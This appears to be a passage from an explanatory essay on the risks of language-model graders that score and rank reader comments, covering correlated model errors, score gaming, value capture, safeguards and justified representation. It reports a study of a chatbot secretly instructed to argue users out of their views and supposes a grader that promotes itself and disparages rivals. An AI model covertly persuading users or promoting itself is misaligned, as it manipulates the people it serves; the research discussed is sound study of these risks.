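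A platform that ranks by score gives its grader this power directly. Some evidence suggests that a grader would favour familiar arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) collected essays from *Room for Debate*, a former *New York Times* series in which invited writers answered the same question, and had language models write essays on the same questions. A model then judged the essays on Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 dimensions. In 62% of debates, it favoured human-written essays whose main argument another writer had also made over those whose main argument was unique. The figure for model-written essays was 63.7%.

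Common arguments may be better, since strong evidence can lead several people to the same conclusion. The researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they can't rule this out.

The same judge compared essays by people and models that made the same main argument. It favoured the model's essay in 96.2% of debates, but the figure fell to 62.7% when it saw only a statement of the main argument. Most of the advantage therefore came from how the models developed and presented the argument.

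This step is weaker wherever readers can find arguments in other ways, for example by following a writer or sorting comments by date.

### Writers adapt to the score

Schools and testing companies scored essays by machine long before language models existed. Their software measured countable features that stood in for good writing. In 2014, Les Perelman, a critic of these systems, created a program that writes gibberish with those features. *BABEL Generator* reports that the program's essays consistently got high scores from several systems, including e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS).

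ETS had already looked for such weaknesses in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), which studied how the software might fail if it were the only grader in a high-stakes exam. ETS added warnings for suspicious essays to later versions, and also developed a warning for Perelman's gibberish. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* replies that detecting the gibberish doesn't address the real problem, because students couldn't run the program that generates it during an exam but could add the same features to an incoherent essay.

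These experiments show that writers could fool the software. They don't show that many writers did so or that their writing got worse. Teachers have worried that machine scoring could harm students' writing. A bibliography from the National Council of Teachers of English summarises one argument, that it may teach students to value surface features over content.

A current language model would probably recognise gibberish, but commenters could still exploit some graders' trust in invented citations.

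#### Value capture

A student who pads an essay to raise its e-rater score knows that the padding is worthless. The problem is more serious when writers stop noticing the difference between the score and what it is supposed to measure. *Value capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how people pick up a simplified version of their values from their surroundings and let it dominate their reasoning. Someone who starts exercising to be healthy may come to care only about losing weight, and Twitter users may come to care about likes instead of understanding and the shared pursuit of truth.

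A commenter who wanted to work out whether free buses are a good idea might come to want a score of 85 instead. They would then have little reason to complain about a bad grader, because a high score would seem the same as a good argument.

Nguyen doesn't count people as captured if they use a metric as a rough guide and adjust it to fit their fuller values. *The Value of Value Capture* accepts the danger but points out that simple scores can also help people get fitter or share housework more fairly. A cogency score could do similar good if it replaced likes, since people who write for likes are already trying to raise a number.

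Nobody seems to have measured value capture among people whose arguments a model scores. A newspaper could do so by asking writers to choose between two edits to a draft, one that raises the score and one that corrects a factual error but leaves the score unchanged. If writers who had used the scores for a year chose the correction less often than new users did, that would be a sign of value capture. Giving feedback in words instead of a number might reduce the risk, because the writer still has to decide whether the criticism is right.

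### New models learn from what people publish

If writers imitate the arguments that graders score highly, later models may learn from a narrower range of arguments. Models already produce a narrow range. In the 195 *New York Times* debates that Kim, Chang and colleagues studied, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave much the same answer, that people should keep the habits that prevent disease but stop trying to make everything sterile. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

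The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers used one representative argument for each model, which hides any variety in its answers, and newspaper editors tend to invite people who disagree. But even when the researchers told the models to vary their arguments as much as possible, a typical model produced only about half of the arguments people had made. The five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

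AI help can also reduce the variety of what people write, even though it may improve individual texts, according to earlier research described in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026). *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites work by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, who found that AI suggestions pushed writing towards Western styles.

None of these studies shows that scores given to writers have changed a later model. AI companies choose their training data, so they could prevent such an effect by keeping older texts and unusual arguments.

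Graders can also influence new models more directly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that developers already use models' rubric scores as rewards in training. A new model can therefore learn a grader's preferences without any commenter adapting to them. Kim, Chang and colleagues also tested two reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models. The reward models favoured common arguments in 67% and 75% of the debates with essays by people, more than the judge that scored argument quality did. Training rewards are therefore a better-supported route to entrenchment than commenters adapting to graders.

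### The same mistakes on every site

If newspapers used graders with unrelated biases, a writer who got an unfairly low grade at one newspaper could do better at another. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even from different companies, shared more of their mistakes, so using better models may not make graders' biases less alike.

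The researchers then simulated employers who rank the same applicants with models and interview the top quarter. The same arithmetic would apply if an author sent an argument to 20 sites and each site published the top quarter of what it received.

| How the 20 sites rank arguments | Arguments that all 20 reject |
|---|---|
| At random, independently | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
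| All with the same model | 75% |

The first figure is .75 raised to the 20th power, and the second comes from the simulation. The third follows because all 20 sites would reject the same three-quarters.

Rejection by every site can be fair, since twenty perfect graders would all reject the same bad arguments. The harm comes when a good argument has a feature that all the models penalise.

In a job market, the problem partly corrects itself because each applicant can accept only one job, so applicants with several offers leave the other jobs open. In the simulation, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model. This might also happen with opinion pieces, which newspapers often want exclusively. But the same comment can appear on 20 sites at once, so its acceptance on one site doesn't free a place for a different comment on another.

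Rao and Callison-Burch found that models shared mistakes on a task closer to grading arguments. On essays by people learning English, four models agreed more with one another (average weighted kappa of .38) than with human raters (.18). One of the four, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning, while the other three are ordinary language models. Even so, when Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the other models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

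Some of this agreement may arise because the models are all strict graders, and a newspaper could correct for that strictness. On six of seven sets of texts with graded scales, all four models gave lower average scores than people did.

### Critics of the standard score badly

Suppose a rubric gives personal testimony little credit, and a bus rider objects to that rule by describing what other passengers go through when they can't afford the fare. The grader would apply the same rule to the objection and give it a low score. If the site hid low-scoring comments, readers might never learn that anyone disagreed with the rubric.

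Critics can sometimes avoid this by arguing in the approved style. Young and Sanders, for example, used academic prose to make their cases against dispassionate argument. But relying on that style favours critics with an academic education, who are not the people Young and Sanders were most worried about.

No study appears to have tested this step directly. Philosophybear checked whether essays in the review contest lost points for going against mainstream opinion or the views of the blog's readers, and found no clear sign that they did. Both the models and the readers slightly preferred essays with bolder claims. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of 57 essays could easily miss a moderate effect, and the test didn't cover criticism of the grading standard.

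A newspaper could run a better test by collecting real objections to its rubric and having people rewrite them in the style the rubric rewards. If the rewritten versions scored much higher than the originals, the grader would be filtering its critics by style. The simplest remedy is to publish comments about the grading system on a separate page, without scores.

### Evidence that quiet influence is weak

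All of this matters less if what people see has little effect on what they think. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a custom-built chatbot. For some, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

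One reason was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the topic mentioned. More exposure didn't seem to help, though. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

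Participants were also somewhat more likely than others to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign, because it has to show up in what the chatbot writes.

This is good evidence that a company can't easily change minds by secretly editing a chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about graders. A grader scores every comment, so its influence doesn't depend on a particular topic coming up. The arguments it promotes are also openly persuasive, and readers can't easily notice which comments are missing.

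Stray and colleagues' six-month trial of re-ranked social media feeds is a closer comparison, and its effects were also very small. Both trials suggest that most people don't simply follow what an algorithm shows them. Neither tested whether writers adapt to scores or new models learn from them, and those effects could build up over a much longer time.

### Are graders worse than editors?

Newspaper editors have always chosen which letters to print, and their own views affect the choice. Human raters are also hard to examine. ETS (2013) reports that they can apply criteria inconsistently over time, and that researchers know little about what goes on in a rater's mind. A newspaper can test a language model overnight on thousands of matched arguments for opposing sides, but an editor given the same test would soon realise what it was for.

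One important advantage of human gatekeepers is that they differ more from one another. On the main dataset, Kohli estimates that ten people provide about 5.8 independent votes, while the panel of nine models provides about 2.2. If the political leanings of editors and graders were roughly as correlated as their errors on this dataset, the average leaning of ten editors would typically be 42% as large as that of one editor (1/√5.8). For nine different models, it would be 68% as large as that of one model (1/√2.2). Each model would then have to be about 40% less biased than each editor to leave readers with the same overall slant. If every newspaper used the same model, that model would have to be almost 60% less biased.

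These figures come from crowd workers judging how sentences relate, not from editors judging politics. Editors often have similar backgrounds, so they may be less independent than crowd workers. But the calculation shows how a grader could be fairer than the editor it replaces and still make public debate as a whole more one-sided. A newspaper that tests only its own grader would not detect this effect.

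### What the usual safeguards can and cannot do

| Safeguard | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rubric and prompt | Secrecy about the standard | How the model interprets the standard | Writing for the score gets easier |
| Graders from several makers | One company's quirks or tampering | Mistakes that models share | More requests |
| Graders chosen by readers | One standard for everybody | Echo chambers and the power of the default | Readers no longer see the same discussion |
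| Outside audits | Hidden bias and unannounced changes | Biases nobody tests for | Skilled testers and access |
| Appeal to a person | Individual mistakes | Mistakes that nobody appeals | Staff time |
| Limits on use | Dependence on a single score | Biases in whatever else ranks comments | Fewer benefits from scoring |

Publishing a rubric lets people object to it, but also shows them how to raise their scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that essays by a language model instructed to satisfy each part of the rubric scored higher than students' essays. Students have access to the same criteria and could in principle do the same. This isn't always bad, since writing for a rubric that rewards answering objections means answering them. The danger comes from features that the grading model rewards but the rubric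 doesn't mention, such as length.

Adding a second company's model as a grader protects against a secret change to the first, but models from different companies may still judge alike. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, even though they come from different companies. Philosophybear got much closer to readers' preferences by averaging two models from the same company. A newspaper should therefore choose models by testing whether their mistakes differ.

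Disagreement between models can also show where to use human judgment. When at least one of Kohli's nine models disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when all nine agreed. But the models disagreed on 68% of the items, so a newspaper that sent every such comment to a person would save little work.

If readers could choose between graders, no single rubric writer would control the discussion. One reader might prefer a grader that rewards evidence, and another might prefer one that rewards personal experience. But people could also choose a grader because it scores their own views highly. Philosophybear raises the same concern about recommendations tailored to each reader. A newspaper could reduce the problem by offering graders that differ in their criteria but have all passed the same tests for stance bias.

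**Outside audits.** Auditors need the right to publish what they find. Perelman describes being offered access to a scoring system only if the company could review any publication and remove references to itself. Audits should also cover more than one site at a time. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but researchers have rarely studied what happens when many employers use similar ones. An auditor of newspapers could send the same arguments to all of their graders and count the good ones that fail with every grader.

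Appeals take a lot of editors' time if a site removes many comments. The *New York Times* op-ed mentioned earlier had 1,317 comments. If the newspaper hid the lowest-scoring tenth and half of those writers appealed, an editor spending two minutes on each appeal would need over two hours for that one article. The editor should judge the comment before seeing its score, because people tend to follow a number that looks authoritative.

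Limiting how scores are used is the most dependable safeguard, because it works even against biases nobody has discovered. A newspaper could use scores for private feedback and for part of its ranking, but never to remove a comment. It could also fill two of its ten featured places by lottery. The lottery would barely help the marked-down side in the earlier example, raising its share from about 3.7 places a day to 3.9. Mainly, it would let the newspaper learn how readers respond to comments whose low scores would have kept them from being featured.

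### Justified representation

A platform can also change how it selects comments without changing the scores. One option is *justified representation*, a rule from the theory of elections. Suppose a site has *n* readers and features *k* comments. The rule requires that whenever at least *n*/*k* readers approve of the same comment, at least one of those readers approves of a featured comment.

For example, suppose 12 readers see three featured comments about bus fares. A group then needs four readers to be entitled to representation.

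| Comment | Score | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| A. Free buses would help low-income residents | 9 | Readers 1 to 7 |
| B. Free buses would make boarding faster | 8 | Readers 1 to 7 |
| C. Free buses would end the cost of collecting fares | 7 | Readers 1 to 7 |
| D. The fare money pays for evening buses | 6 | Readers 8 to 12 |

The three highest-scoring comments are A, B and C, but readers 8 to 12 don't approve of any of them. Since these five readers all approve of D, the selection breaks the rule. The best selection that satisfies it is A, B and D, which lowers the total score only from 24 to 23.

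The guarantee is limited. If readers 8 and 9 also approved of A, the site could feature A, B and C after all. Only three readers would be left without a comment they approve of, one too few for the guarantee to apply.

Researchers tested the rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, where people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. About 300 Americans had answered ten questions. For each question, the researchers selected eight comments using three kinds of score, with and without the rule. One score was an average of Jigsaw's ratings for qualities such as reasoning, nuance and respect.

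| Comments selected by | Participants with no approved comment, without the rule | With the rule | How often the selection met the rule anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | 30% |
| Approval across political groups | 15% | 4% | 50% |
| Jigsaw's quality ratings | 4% | 2% | 100% |

The researchers report that the average share of participants with no approved comment fell from 14% to 4% with the rule, although the three figures without the rule average about 12%, not 14%. In the worst case, the share fell from 28% to 9%. The rule hardly lowered the scores of the selected comments.

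The comments selected by quality rating represented the most people, even though the classifiers had no information about who approved of what. This is evidence against the entrenchment argument. Selecting by popularity, which resembles what many sites already do, left out more than four times as many people as selecting by quality. However, the test covered only one topic, and the researchers had to infer many of the approvals because participants didn't vote on every comment. They also re-ranked old comments without showing the results to anyone.

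Justified representation protects views that many people already share, whether or not the arguments for them are good. On a site with 1,000 readers and ten featured comments, it does not protect a view that fewer than 100 people approve of. A new and correct objection might start with no supporters, so a site that uses the rule still needs another way to show readers unpopular arguments.

### Why trust may be harder than building the tools

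These safeguards help only if people use graders that have them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that this may become the hardest part. As AI systems do more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build powerful tools for judging what is true. It will be harder to get people to trust the right tools than to build them, and harder to check their accuracy where there is no clear answer to compare their judgments with.

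Forethought calls one danger "trust lock-in". People use tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool more trusted. A mediocre grader that was released early could therefore keep its position after better ones appeared, especially if it recommended itself and criticised its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also build a grader that only seems neutral.

This reasoning applies well to argument graders. They are already easy to build, as philosophybear's one-day project shows, and bad ones are hard to detect because argument quality has no answer key. But trust could also protect a good grader from a worse competitor, so lock-in is harmful only if the worse grader wins. Forethought notes that some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway, and that people who worry about lock-in might be making a mistake if they leave that advantage to others.

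Forethought recommends open tools that outsiders can inspect, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on testing tools and publishing the results, which could cost less than building their own. Such an organisation could regularly test argument graders for stance bias and for how well they handle missing premises, and report which models make the same mistakes. A newspaper could then choose a grader based on its test results rather than its popularity with other newspapers.
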